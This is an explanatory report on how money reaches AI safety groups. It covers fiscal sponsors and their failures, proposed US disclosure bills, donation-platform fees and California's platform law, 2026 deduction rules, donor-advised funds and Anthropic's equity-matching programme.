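A donor can also get a sponsor's projects into trouble. Effective Ventures was two linked charities, one British and one American, that housed projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. The projects included 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2022, the two charities received about $26.8 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its foundation. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder,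 Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

A bankrupt donor's estate can often reclaim recent gifts for its creditors, even from a charity that knew nothing about a fraud. In December 2023, Effective Ventures agreed to pay the FTX estate the full $26.8 million. The two charities owed this money regardless of which projects had spent it, so even a project that had never received FTX money depended on the finances of a charity with this debt.

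The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. It found that the trustees had acted quickly after FTX collapsed and had met their legal duties. One trustee, Nick Beckstead, had also run FTX's main grantmaking fund, which gave the commission good reason to look for conflicts of interest. It found that the charity had lacked a formal process for handling them, but found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money.

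Effective Ventures then decided to break up. Projects including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, have since become separate organisations. Each now needs its own board and accounts, but a claim against one no longer threatens the others.

In February 2024, Open Collective Foundation, an American charity that sponsored more than 600 groups, told them that it would dissolve by the end of the year because its fees did not cover the cost of its services. The closure involved no scandal or missing money. The foundation stopped accepting donations in March and ended its sponsorships on September 30, so the groups had about seven months to find another sponsor, set up their own charity or spend what they had left. At the IRS's early 2026 pace, seven months would be barely enough for most groups to get their own exemption, and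 too short for some.

Unlike FNC's projects, which lost money, Open Collective Foundation's projects mainly lost time. Losing a sponsor at short notice could still end a three-person project that depends on work visas and a grant only a public charity can receive.

### What the sponsor's return leaves out

A donor checking on a sponsored project will usually start with the sponsor's Form 990. The information they find there depends on the project's legal arrangement with the sponsor. The Joint Committee on Taxation describes the current rules for reporting grants, and a separate schedule covers companies the sponsor owns.

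| Who does the work | What the sponsor's return must show |
|---|---|
| A team inside the sponsor | Nothing about the team by name; its spending is part of the sponsor's totals |
| A separate US organisation that receives more than $5,000 | Its name, tax number, grant amount and purpose |
| US researchers who receive grants as individuals | The type of grant, the number of recipients and the total, but no names |
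| A foreign organisation that receives more than $5,000 | Its region, grant amount and purpose, but not its name |
| A company the sponsor owns | Its name, main activity, income and assets |

An AI safety team that works inside a sponsor can therefore spend $1 million a year without appearing anywhere on a tax return, which is odd, because a $6,000 grant to a separate US group gets its own line. The sponsor may choose to mention its projects, and an outsider can fill some of the gaps from funders' records.

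### What the government has proposed

On April 23, 2026, the US Treasury said the IRS planned to revise Form 990 to get clearer reporting on fiscal sponsorship and on government grants and contracts. The announcement, *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding*, describes fiscal sponsorship as lawful but cites concerns in Congress that some arrangements hide who runs a project and who controls its money. It does not give the new questions, and the Treasury expects to publish proposed rules and take public comments before changing anything. In October, Nonprofit Law Blog listed guidance on fiscal sponsorship and reporting among the projects in the government's plan for 2026–27, so the existing form still applies.

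H.R. 9721, the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act, would write a reporting requirement into the tax code. The version that the committee approved, the House Ways and Means Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9721* (2026), would make a sponsor report five things about each arrangement:

- the name of each party, except individuals
- the total amount it made available or transferred to the project that year
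- a description of the activities the money paid for
- the name of the person who manages the arrangement for the sponsor
- the date the arrangement began and, if it is over, the date it ended

The bill would also impose a 20% tax on charities for "improper conduit arrangements", in which a charity collects money for a particular person or group with no tax exemption and fails to control how they use it. Donors already risk losing their deductions for such gifts, and the bill would state this in the statute.

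If a charity knowingly passed $100,000 to a researcher in this way, it would owe $20,000. A manager who agreed to the payment, knowing the arrangement was improper, could owe another $5,000. If the charity did not try to recover the money or otherwise correct the transfer, it would owe a further $100,000, and a manager who refused to help correct it could owe up to $20,000. The first version of the bill taxed any amount transferred, but the committee's chairman added the word "knowingly" in his amendment, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Chairman's Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026).

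The House Ways and Means Committee voted 23 to 15 on July 22 to send the bill to the full House (*Votes of the Committee*, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version, which the bill tracker PolicyRisk lists as S. 5083. Neither bill is law. Nonprofit Law Blog's October summary listed no action on H.R. 9721 after the July vote. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so supporters may have to start again.

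The SPONSOR Act, a separate bill that isn't law either, would make a charity bear any criminal liability arising from a project it sponsors. The charity would also bear civil liability if the project aided terrorism, or used force, threats or obstruction to interfere with people's constitutional rights or to stop goods moving in commerce. Senators Ted Cruz and Ted Budd introduced the bill in February 2026, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee. FastDemocracy's *HR 7799* (2026) shows that the House version went to the Ways and Means Committee in March.

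The Office of Sen. Ted Cruz presents the U.S. Senate's *Stop Proxy Organizations Nurturing Subversive Operations and Riots Act* (2026) as a response to political violence, which Cruz says organisations fund through sponsorships. The bill's text could also cover AI protest groups. If members of a sponsored group deliberately blocked lorries carrying chips to a data centre, the company harmed could have a claim against the sponsor. The sponsor could defend itself by showing that it had done due diligence and exercised reasonable oversight.

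The change might be modest for a sponsor that employs the project's team, because an employer is already liable for much of what its staff do at work. It would be much larger for a sponsor that only makes grants to a separate group. The criminal provision doesn't list the conduct it covers, so it could matter to research groups even though they don't plan to block lorries. A sponsor might worry more about a project that tests AI agents' hacking skills, because a test could break the law.

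### The case for disclosure

Supporters of H.R. 9721 argue that the public gives up tax revenue when donors deduct their gifts, so it should be able to see which projects benefit. Representative Lloyd Smucker, who introduced the bill, concedes that most sponsors act responsibly. He says in Ripon Advance's *Smucker-led Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act heads to full House* (2026) that more transparency would strengthen public confidence in sponsors.

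The supporters' main example is Alliance for Global Justice, a charity that sponsored Samidoun. In October 2024, the Treasury designated Samidoun as a sham charity that raised money for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a designated terrorist organisation. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026*, the Alliance never had to disclose Samidoun as a project on its Form 990. The case shows a real gap in reporting, but one extreme example is little evidence of how common abuse is.

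### The objections

Nonprofit groups and lawyers object most strongly to the bill's definition of fiscal sponsorship. Independent Sector, a national association of charities and foundations, says many experts think the definition needs work. Its *House committee advances nonprofit bills in partisan markup* notes that the committee voted less than a week after the bill appeared.

The nonprofit lawyer Gene Takagi explains why in Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721*. One of the two ways an arrangement can meet the definition is if the charity receives and administers money "on behalf of" someone else for a fee. But the definition also requires the charity to keep discretion and control over the money, and a charity with real control receives gifts on its own behalf. Takagi thinks properly run sponsorships would not meet this part of the definition, whether the project is inside the sponsor or receives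 grants from it.

The other way is for the charity to raise money publicly for a named project that it carries out itself, under an arrangement that either side can end. This appears to cover teams housed inside a sponsor, but Takagi worries that it also covers ordinary charities. Suppose a research institute publicly raises money for a study of AI deception, and one donor signs a gift agreement that she can cancel. The institute is running its own project with its own staff, but it might have to report the agreement as fiscal sponsorship. An agreement with a private foundation would not count, because the other party must not be exempt under section 501(a), and private foundations are exempt.

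Takagi also thinks the reporting would be enormously costly and that the bill seems intended to target a few dozen organisations. The cost argument looks weaker for AI safety sponsors. A sponsor with 15 projects should already know how much each one spent and when it joined. A sponsor with 600 would have more work, but should also have this information. FNC might have struggled to produce it, and annual reporting could have forced it to fix its records sooner.

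The fear of political targeting is harder to dismiss. The Treasury promised in its announcement to expose "extremist activity", and Bloomberg Law's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026) reports that Democrats and left-leaning groups expect the administration to use the new information against organisations it dislikes. A public list of projects would also make such targeting easier for any future administration. Sponsors might respond by turning away controversial projects, including some that campaign against AI companies. Not all the critics are on the left. Takagi links to a Philanthropy Roundtable paper that he describes as a conservative argument that such monitoring is unnecessary.

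The bill's vagueness would be easier to fix. It tells the Treasury to write rules on which arrangements count and what "discretion and control" means. Congress could decide which arrangements count itself, by limiting the definition to projects that a charity houses or funds for a fee under a sponsorship agreement. Adler & Colvin report that nonprofit leaders have asked legislators to withdraw the bill and work with them on a clearer one. The firm adds that some sponsors may be able to lobby on the bill without it counting toward their lobbying limit, because the limit has an exception for legislation that affects a charity's own powers or tax status.

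### What the bill would show about an AI safety project

Suppose H.R. 9721 became law with its current dates, and Maya's project was part of a sponsor that raised money for it from the public. If the sponsor used the calendar year, the requirement would first apply to its 2028 return, which would be due in May 2029, or November with an extension.

A reader would learn how much money the sponsor made available for the project in 2028, what the project did and when it started. A donor could compare the amount with the project's stated budget, and check later returns to see whether the project had grown or left the sponsor.

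The reader might not learn the project's name. The bill requires the names of the parties but excludes individuals, so if Maya had signed the agreement herself, the entry might not name her or her team. The "principal officer" could be one of the sponsor's managers. The reader might have to recognise the project from a description such as "research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems", which fits several AI safety groups.

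Some projects might not be reported at all. Many AI safety teams get all their money from one or two foundations and never appeal to the public. The definition covers internal projects only if the sponsor "publicly solicits" money for them, so a sponsor could argue that it did not have to report these teams. On Takagi's reading, the bill also leaves out properly run sponsors that make grants to separate groups, and today's return does not name foreign or individual recipients.

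Even a complete entry would leave out the donors, the researchers' pay and how much of the project's money the sponsor still had. The missing balance is a serious weakness for anyone worried about another FNC, because FNC could have correctly reported how much each project spent in 2024 while owing the projects more than it had in the bank. To discover such a shortfall, a project or donor would still have to ask for the sponsor's audited accounts and check whether it had enough money to cover its restricted funds.

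## What happens to a gift made through a donation platform?

The donation button on an AI safety group's website often leads to another organisation's site. METR's *Why donate?* recommends giving through Every.org, and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, links to the same platform. Every.org is a charity, so the donor is legally giving to Every.org, which then makes a grant to METR or MATS. If METR took the card payment itself, through a company such as Stripe, the donor would be giving to METR.

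### Who receives the gift?

A payment processor such as Stripe accepts the donor's payment, confirms it with the bank or card network and moves the money into the nonprofit's bank account, according to Stripe's *Nonprofit payment processors explained*. A platform charity such as Every.org or PayPal Giving Fund instead becomes the owner of the gift.

| | Payment processor | Platform charity |
|---|---|---|
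| Who legally receives the gift? | The charity the donor chose | The platform charity |
| Who issues the tax receipt? | The charity the donor chose | The platform charity |
| When does the gift count for tax? | When the card payment goes through | When the card payment goes through, even if the chosen charity gets the money the next year |
| Who learns the donor's name? | Normally the charity the donor chose | The platform charity, and often the chosen charity too |
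| What if the chosen charity can't take the money? | The payment fails, or the donor asks that charity for a refund | The platform charity can send the money to a similar charity |

A donor who gives to MATS through Every.org on December 30, 2026 can claim the deduction for 2026, even if MATS gets the money in January. The donor should keep Every.org's receipt. For any gift of $250 or more, the IRS requires a written acknowledgment from the organisation that received it, which here is Every.org, so a thank-you email from MATS would not be enough.

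Donors on Every.org can choose whether to share their contact details, unless the charity requires them, according to the help page *Why should I use Every.org to donate?*. This matters to METR because it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR receives its Every.org money in batches and would struggle to apply that rule to an anonymous gift. The money is also unrestricted, so a donor can't use Every.org to fund a particular study at METR.

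If a charity closes or loses its tax exemption before the money reaches it, Every.org may choose a similar charity or ask the donor for another recommendation (*What are your Nonprofit State Disclosures?*). Every.org gives refunds only in cases of fraud. PayPal Giving Fund (2024) may also redirect money, and gives refunds only in exceptional circumstances. If a platform had no say over the money, it would be a conduit, and donors' deductions would be at risk.

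### How much of $1,000 arrives?

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, lets donors give through Every.org or through Giving What We Can, which processes gifts for several AI safety groups (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). The table shows how much Forethought would get from an American's $1,000 gift at Every.org's current rates, if Forethought has connected its bank account to the platform.

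| Payment through Every.org | Fee | Amount that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard | 2.2% plus $0.30 | $977.70 |
| American Express | 3.5% | $965.00 |
| PayPal or Venmo | 1.99% | $980.10 |
| Bank transfer | None | $1,000.00 |

A charity with a connected bank account gets its money weekly. One paid through Every.org's partner For Good waits four to six weeks and pays another 1.5%, which would reduce the Visa gift to about $963. Payment through PayPal Grants is free but takes four to five weeks.

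If the donor chose Giving What We Can instead, Forethought would get $1,000 minus the payment company's charge. Giving What We Can adds no fee of its own, shows an estimate before the donor pays, and charges nothing for a bank transfer, according to its page *What fees are charged on donations?*

A charity with its own Stripe account would pay the same fee on the Visa gift, because Stripe's discounted rate for nonprofits is also 2.2% plus 30 cents. Every.org can match that rate because it pays its own costs from foundation grants and tips, which it asks donors to add at checkout. According to *How does Every.org work?*, donors can decline to tip, but charities can't remove the request.

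MATS warns donors that its Every.org link automatically requests a 15% tip. On a $1,000 gift, the donor pays $1,150 unless they change the tip. The $150 is deductible, but it supports Every.org rather than AI safety research. If a donor spends $1,000 in total and leaves the tip in place, MATS receives about $870 before fees.

Platforms that don't take tips usually charge a fee instead. Givebutter, a commercial platform, charged 3% in June 2026 if a charity switched tips off, plus 2.9% and 30 cents for card processing. The charity would then receive $940.70 from a $1,000 gift. Every.org is cheaper for a charity whose donors notice the tip box.

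### Employer matching

Some employers match their staff's donations, so a $1,000 gift can bring a charity $2,000 before fees. Donors to MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, can use the search tool on its donation page to check whether their employer matches gifts. MIRI asks donors who expect a match to send it an email.

Employees often give through a site that their employer buys from a company such as Benevity or CyberGrants. A charity that works with the company typically receives the gift and issues the receipt. For Benevity's US programmes, that charity is generally the American Online Giving Foundation. The employer's match is a separate gift that may arrive later, and the employee can't deduct it.

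CyberGrants (2021) lets an employee choose another charity within ten business days if the first has lost its exemption, appears on a government watch list or refuses the money, provided the employer has switched on this option. The employee can't get the money back, because it has already gone irrevocably into a donor-advised fund.

Matching won't help METR raise money from the people who work at frontier AI companies, because it can't accept their original gifts.

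### California's law on donation platforms

California was the first state to write a law specifically for online donation platforms, partly in response to complaints about where donations went. In 2020, PayPal Giving Fund settled a case in which nearly two dozen states said it had not been open enough with donors about this, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Outcomes Review* (2026).

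California's AB 488, which took effect in January 2023, covers platforms that let Californians give online, such as GoFundMe and PayPal, and the platform charities that work with them. Both must register with the state attorney general, file annual reports and deliver donations promptly with an account of any fees. Before a donor completes a gift, the site must clearly warn that the chosen charity might not receive the money and explain the main reasons why.

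Under AB 488, a platform may list a charity without its permission if the platform meets certain conditions. These include telling donors that the charity has not agreed, and removing the charity if it objects in writing. A 2019 bill would have required platforms to get written permission before using a charity's name, but it never got out of committee.

In October 2025, many charities learned that GoFundMe had used public data to create donation pages for about 1.4 million US nonprofits, mostly without asking them. Charities complained that the pages could confuse donors and draw people away from their own websites. GoFundMe apologised and said it would make the pages opt-in.

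### How thousands of charities lost online donations

AB 488 also lets platforms raise money only for charities in "good standing". A charity failed this test if the IRS or California's Franchise Tax Board had revoked its tax exemption, or if the attorney general had barred it from operating or raising money in the state.

California's law on fundraising platforms was meant to protect donors from fraud. Wu (2026), in *California Amended Key Fundraising Platform Rules*, reports that when it took effect, platforms suddenly blocked thousands of charities across the country. Many, perhaps most, had only minor problems with their California registration, which took months to fix because of agency backlogs.

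World Central Kitchen, which feeds people after disasters, lost its good standing in April 2024 because of filing delays. The attorney general had not accused it of misusing money. It lost millions of dollars in donations while responding to several emergencies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2026). Fresno Building Healthy Communities, a much smaller group, could not raise money or receive grants for eight months after a complicated audit delayed its Form 990.

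A charity can lose gifts even after it fixes the problem. Platforms check a list that the attorney general updates every two weeks, and they face deadlines for dealing with money they can't deliver, so a platform may have to send a donation elsewhere before the corrected list appears.

Every.org applies the California rule to US charities, except when the gift is a grant from a donor-advised fund. A group in Texas or Massachusetts could therefore lose its ordinary Every.org gifts because of a California form. AI safety groups that rely on December fundraising would be wise to check California's online registry in the autumn, so they have time to fix any problem.

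### What AB 2221 changes

Governor Gavin Newsom approved AB 2221 on September 27, 2026. Its main change is to remove IRS revocation from the definition of good standing, so platforms will no longer have to check the IRS's list to comply with the California law. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Charitable Fundraising Platform* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for this change.

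CalMatters (2026) summarises the other main provisions:

- Platforms must tell donors in advance what will happen to their money if the chosen charity can't receive it.
- Shops and other sites that ask for up to $10 at checkout can put some of the required disclosures behind a link.
- Charities and platforms must file through the attorney general's online service, which must support fully electronic administration by January 1, 2028.

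Wu considers the good standing change perhaps the most important part of the law. But she says most of the trouble came from state registration, and a charity that is late with its California filings can still lose its good standing. The change may not help a charity whose exemption the IRS has revoked either, because Every.org's rules still require a current exemption.

An earlier version of the bill would have automatically restored the good standing of a charity that had filed late if the state did not process its paperwork within ten days. CalNonprofits, the association that sponsored the bill, argued that the existing delays were unconstitutional, citing *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court treated charitable fundraising as protected speech. The summary of the final law does not include the ten-day rule, so faster processing now depends largely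 on the new online system.

### What donors can deduct in 2026

In *Form 1040-ES* (2026), the IRS confirms the $1,000 deduction for donors who don't itemise and the 0.5% floor for those who do. The standard deduction for 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing jointly.

Itemising can now save a donor less on small gifts. The table shows how much tax four single donors would save by giving $1,000 directly to a charity.

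| Donor | Amount deducted | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't itemise, 22% tax bracket, no other gifts | $1,000 | $220 |
| Itemises, 24% bracket, income of $150,000, no other gifts | $250 | $60 |
| Itemises, 24% bracket, income of $150,000, has already given $750 | $1,000 | $240 |
| Itemises, top bracket, other gifts already exceed 0.5% of income | $946 | $350 |

The last donor deducts less than $1,000 because of a new limit for people in the 37% bracket, which starts at $640,600 of taxable income for a single person and $768,700 for a couple filing jointly. They lose 2/37 of their itemised deductions, or about $54 on a $1,000 gift. Deducting the remaining $946 at 37% saves $350, so the maximum saving is 35 cents per dollar, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) explains.

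Most donors can't recover what they lose to the 0.5% rule. According to Thomson Reuters' *What OBBB means for your clients*, they can carry it into a later year only if they have also exceeded one of the older limits on how much of their income they can deduct. Some donors may be able to deduct more by making two years' gifts in one year. A couple with an income of $200,000 who itemise and give $5,000 in each of two years can deduct $4,000 each time, or $8,000 in total. If they give $10,000 in one year and itemise, they can deduct $9,000.

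Donors who don't itemise may lose their deduction if they give through a platform, because that deduction excludes gifts to donor-advised funds. Every.org's help page *What is the 501(c)(3) tax-exempt status of Every.org?* describes the platform's structure as a donor-advised fund. But the legal definition generally requires the charity holding the fund to identify it with a particular donor's contributions, so a one-off gift that Every.org pools with others may not count. Money that a donor puts into an Every.org giving account to distribute later is much more likely to count. A donor who wants to be sure of the deduction can give directly to the charity, for example by posting a cheque to MATS.

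### Giving to a group in another country

Donors in other countries, like those in the US, usually need a charity in their own country to receive a gift meant for a foreign group. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, uses Giving What We Can to reach donors in several countries.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Donate* page, American and Dutch donors who give this way can deduct their gifts. British donors can use Gift Aid, which lets the charity claim back basic-rate tax from the government. If a British taxpayer gives £1,000, Giving What We Can claims another £250, making £1,250 before payment fees. A donor who paid less than £250 in income and capital gains tax that year must pay the difference.

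Germans and Swiss who give more than €20,000 can deduct their gifts by using a different intermediary, Effektiv Spenden. A German giving €1,000 can still use Giving What We Can, but gets no tax relief.

Fees can also cancel out the Gift Aid on small gifts from British donors to American groups. The Anglo-American Charity, a British intermediary for such gifts, has charged 4% on gifts of up to £15,000, with a minimum fee of £250. A £5,000 gift becomes £6,250 with Gift Aid, and £6,000 after the fee. On a £1,000 gift, the minimum fee takes all of the £250 that Gift Aid adds.

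## How do donor-advised funds and regranting programmes pass money on?

Donors with company shares to give often use a donor-advised fund instead of a donation website. Many employees of AI companies have such shares, so these funds could soon hold a great deal of money that might go to AI safety. Regranting programmes choose small projects and individual researchers that a busy donor would be unlikely to find.

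### How a donor-advised fund works

Suppose Priya works for an AI company and wants to give away $100,000.

1. She gives the money to a charity that runs donor-advised funds, and the charity credits it to an account in her name. She can't take it back.
2. She deducts the gift that year, even if no research group has received anything yet.
3. The charity owns the money and usually invests it. The investments grow free of tax, and the charity charges a fee.
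4. When she is ready, she recommends a grant, such as $20,000 to MATS. The charity checks that MATS is eligible and normally agrees, although it may refuse.
5. The charity pays MATS. Priya gets no second deduction, because this grant is the charity's own.

Federal law sets no deadline for the fourth step, so an account can legally pay out nothing for decades. Some charities prod donors who have been inactive for years.

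The law is stricter about who can receive the money. A charity owes a 20% tax if it pays a grant from a donor-advised fund to an individual, so Priya can't use her account to support an independent researcher directly. If the grant goes to a group that isn't a public charity, the charity generally has to supervise it as a private foundation would.

A rich donor's main alternative is to set up a private foundation.

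| | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say on grants? | The charity that runs the fund | The foundation's board, which the donor can control |
| Required yearly payout | None for each account | About 5% of investment assets |
| Tax on investment income | None | 1.39% |
| Most the donor can deduct in a year | 60% of income for cash, 30% for appreciated shares | 30% for cash, 20% for appreciated shares |
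| Deduction for shares in an unlisted company | Market value | Usually only what the donor paid |
| What the public return shows | Grants from all accounts together | Each grant, and the names of large donors |

Donors can carry unused deductions forward for five years, but a very large gift can still exceed the limits. If Priya earned $1 million a year and gave $10 million of shares to her fund, she could deduct about $300,000 a year for six years but would never deduct the other $8.2 million.

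### Why donors give shares instead of selling them

Suppose Priya's $100,000 is in shares she bought for $10,000 several years ago. In the table, she pays the top federal rates and has already given enough that year to exceed the 0.5% floor.

| | Sells the shares and gives the cash | Gives the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the $90,000 gain, at 23.8% | $21,420 | None |
| Amount the charity receives | $78,580 | $100,000 |
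| Tax the deduction saves her | About $27,500 | $35,000 |

The charity can sell the shares the next day without owing tax on the gain. Priya would get the same benefit by giving the shares directly to MATS, but a small charity may not have a brokerage account, and she may want to divide the money among ten groups over several years. California taxes gains too, so the tax saving is larger for donors who live there.

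Employees who receive shares as compensation often pay income tax on them at that point, and only later growth counts as a gain. If Priya's shares had been worth $90,000 when she paid that tax, giving them would avoid tax on only $10,000. She can deduct their full value only if she has held them for more than a year.

The timing of a gift can also affect the donor's tax. In *Estate of Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023), a couple gave shares in a family company to a donor-advised fund two days before the company's sale closed. The Tax Court decided that the sale was already practically certain, so the couple owed tax on the gain. It also denied their deduction because their appraisal didn't meet the rules. Shares are much simpler to give once a company is listed on a stock exchange, because they no longer need an appraisal.

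### Anthropic's matching programme

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, it sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Three trading days later they closed at $87.64.

The company had encouraged staff to pledge equity long before that. In 2022 it offered to add three shares for each one an employee donated, on up to half of the employee's equity grant. By 2025 it offered new staff a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of the grant. Plan documents filed with the listing show that both rates still apply, with longer-serving employees getting the higher one. About half the staff take part.

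The older terms are far more generous. An early employee with a grant of 100,000 shares could pledge 50,000, and Anthropic would add 150,000. At $83 a share, charity would receive $16.6 million. Under the newer terms, someone with the same grant could pledge 25,000 shares and Anthropic would add 25,000, for a total of about $4.2 million at the same price.

Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares and works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press, 2026). Class N shares carry no votes but otherwise have nearly the same rights as ordinary Class A shares, and they generally become Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A charity that plans to sell should therefore lose little by receiving Class N instead of Class A.

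Most of this money isn't available yet. Most shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the prospectus of November 18, so the restriction could last until mid-May 2027. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before then either. A research group would be unwise to hire in January based on a friendly conversation with an Anthropic employee.

### The founders' pledge and the company's own fund

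Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. The company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, so nobody could force a founder to give. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holding at roughly 1.69 billion shares. The founders could fulfil the pledge through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds.

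A founder can also give generously without losing influence over the company. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company of their own, and each can remain a member of it by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing.

Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it owns outright. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this structure over a 501(c)(3) organisation so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts. But a transfer to a company's own subsidiary is not a gift to charity, so the legal restrictions on charitable assets don't apply until the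 fund gives something to a charity.

Press reports often add these commitments together, although some are much firmer than others.

| Commitment | Reported value | How solid is the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion at $83 a share | The filing gives the number of shares, 846.8 million |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | The filing confirms the pledges, which are not binding |
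| Shares that employees have pledged | About $23 billion at $95 a share | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Anthropic's match for employees | About $53 billion at $95 a share | The filing gives the terms, but the total is TechCrunch's estimate |
| AI wealth's addition to US giving | $37 billion or more a year | A blog post's rough calculation |

TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion combines the fund, the employees' pledges and the match, but leaves out the founders. Canelakes recalculated it at $136 billion using the listing price. The estimates for employees imply an average match of about 2.3 shares for each one pledged. If that is right, roughly two thirds of the pledged shares belong to people on the older three-for-one terms.

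Some harder evidence that the match is large comes from Weinberg, who reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a big non-cash expense for this giving. That expense records what the company has committed, which doesn't establish that any research group has been able to spend the money.

It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. The founders haven't settled on recipients, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are seeking donations from the same employees.

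### Giving OpenAI shares

OpenAI had not listed its shares by September 2026. Staff at a private company usually need its permission to transfer shares, so whether an OpenAI employee can give shares to a donor-advised fund depends on the company's rules as well as on tax law.

Employees who can't donate equity may still be able to sell some and donate the cash. OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single round in 2025. Anyone who donated the proceeds would first have owed tax on the gain, as Priya does in the left-hand column of the table on her shares.

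### How regranting programmes choose projects

If Priya wants to support an independent researcher, her donor-advised fund can make a grant to a charity that runs a regranting programme or pooled fund. That charity can then choose to pay the researcher, provided Priya hasn't already arranged who will get the money.

| Programme | Who legally holds the money? | Who chooses? | What does it publish? |
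|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Manifold for Charity | Individual regrantors, with Manifund's approval | The proposal, the amount and usually the regrantor's reasons |
| Long-Term Future Fund | The charity that houses the fund | A committee of fund managers | Most grants, with amounts and short descriptions |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The donors, until they pay the grants | Donors, after advice from recommenders | The recipient, the amount and the donor |

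Manifund gives each of its regrantors a budget to spend on projects they find promising. A regrantor can back a project within days, without having to persuade a committee. The risk is that an enthusiastic regrantor may be the only person who reviews a proposal, so it helps that Manifund puts proposals online, where anyone can question them.

If a Manifund donor paid into an account and then recommended grants from it, the account could meet the legal definition of a donor-advised fund, in which case its grants to individuals would be taxable. The risk is lower when a regrantor spends someone else's donation, as long as the donor didn't choose the regrantor as a stand-in.

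The Long-Term Future Fund works more like a traditional grantmaker, with managers who assess applications and vote on them. For years the money legally belonged to Effective Ventures, so the fund's managers recommended grants and the charity's trustees were responsible for them. Applicants can ask the fund not to name them, so its public list of grants isn't always complete.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is mostly a process for helping wealthy donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, decide what to fund. Each recommender estimates how valuable extra money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. For example, a recommender might think the first $200,000 would do the most good at one group and the next $200,000 at another. Software combines the recommenders' estimates into a proposed list of grants, and the donors make the final decision. Because the donors hold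 the money, they can also fund groups that aren't charities, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field as small as AI safety. The people best able to judge a proposal on deceptive AI may have worked with the applicant or share a house with them. Committees usually have the conflicted member disclose the connection and stay out of the decision. That works if one of five fund managers knows the applicant, but if four do, the least informed person decides alone. Manifund relies more on disclosure, and its regrantors commonly state any conflict next to their reasons for a grant. Readers can then judge the conflict, although usually after the money has been promised.

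### One gift can appear as income three times

Suppose Priya's fund sends her $100,000 to Manifund, which keeps a 5% fee and grants the rest to Ashgro for a project that Ashgro houses. Each charity correctly reports the money it receives as revenue on its own return.

| Organisation | Revenue | Grants to the next organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Charity that runs Priya's fund | $100,000 | $100,000 |
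| Manifold for Charity | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Ashgro | $95,000 | None |
| Total | $295,000 | $195,000 |

Priya gave $100,000 to AI safety, but the organisations' combined revenue is $295,000 because it also counts the grants they made to each other. Subtracting those grants gives the correct total. If Ashgro charges 7%, the researchers have $88,350 to spend.

The $57,367 that Manifold for Charity granted for AI Safety Camp in 2024 counted as revenue twice, first for Manifold for Charity when donors gave it and then for Ashgro when it received the grant. Any part that donors had sent through a donor-advised fund counted a third time.

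The subtraction is harder with real tax returns. A donor-advised fund may receive shares in 2027 and grant the money in 2031, so the two entries fall in different years and the value will have changed. Large fund charities also serve every cause, from churches to animal shelters, so an estimate for AI safety should not include their total revenue. A better method is usually to add up what research groups and their fiscal sponsors spend on their own work, leaving out grants to each other. This counts a researcher's salary once, however many charities the money passed through.

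### Do donor-advised funds delay giving?

Critics point out that the public pays for these gifts long before it benefits from them. If Priya puts her shares into a fund in 2027, the government loses $35,000 in tax straight away, but the money could stay in the account until 2047. The charity running the fund earns fees on the balance, so it has little financial reason to hurry her. A private foundation can also meet its 5% payout requirement by granting money to a donor-advised fund, which has no deadline for passing it on.

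Defenders reply that donors as a group don't behave this way. Donor-advised funds typically pay out more than 20% of their total assets each year, several times what the law requires of foundations. Many accounts could still be idle, though, because a few active donors can raise the average. A stronger reply is that Priya can never take the money back, whereas without the fund she might have kept her shares and never donated them.

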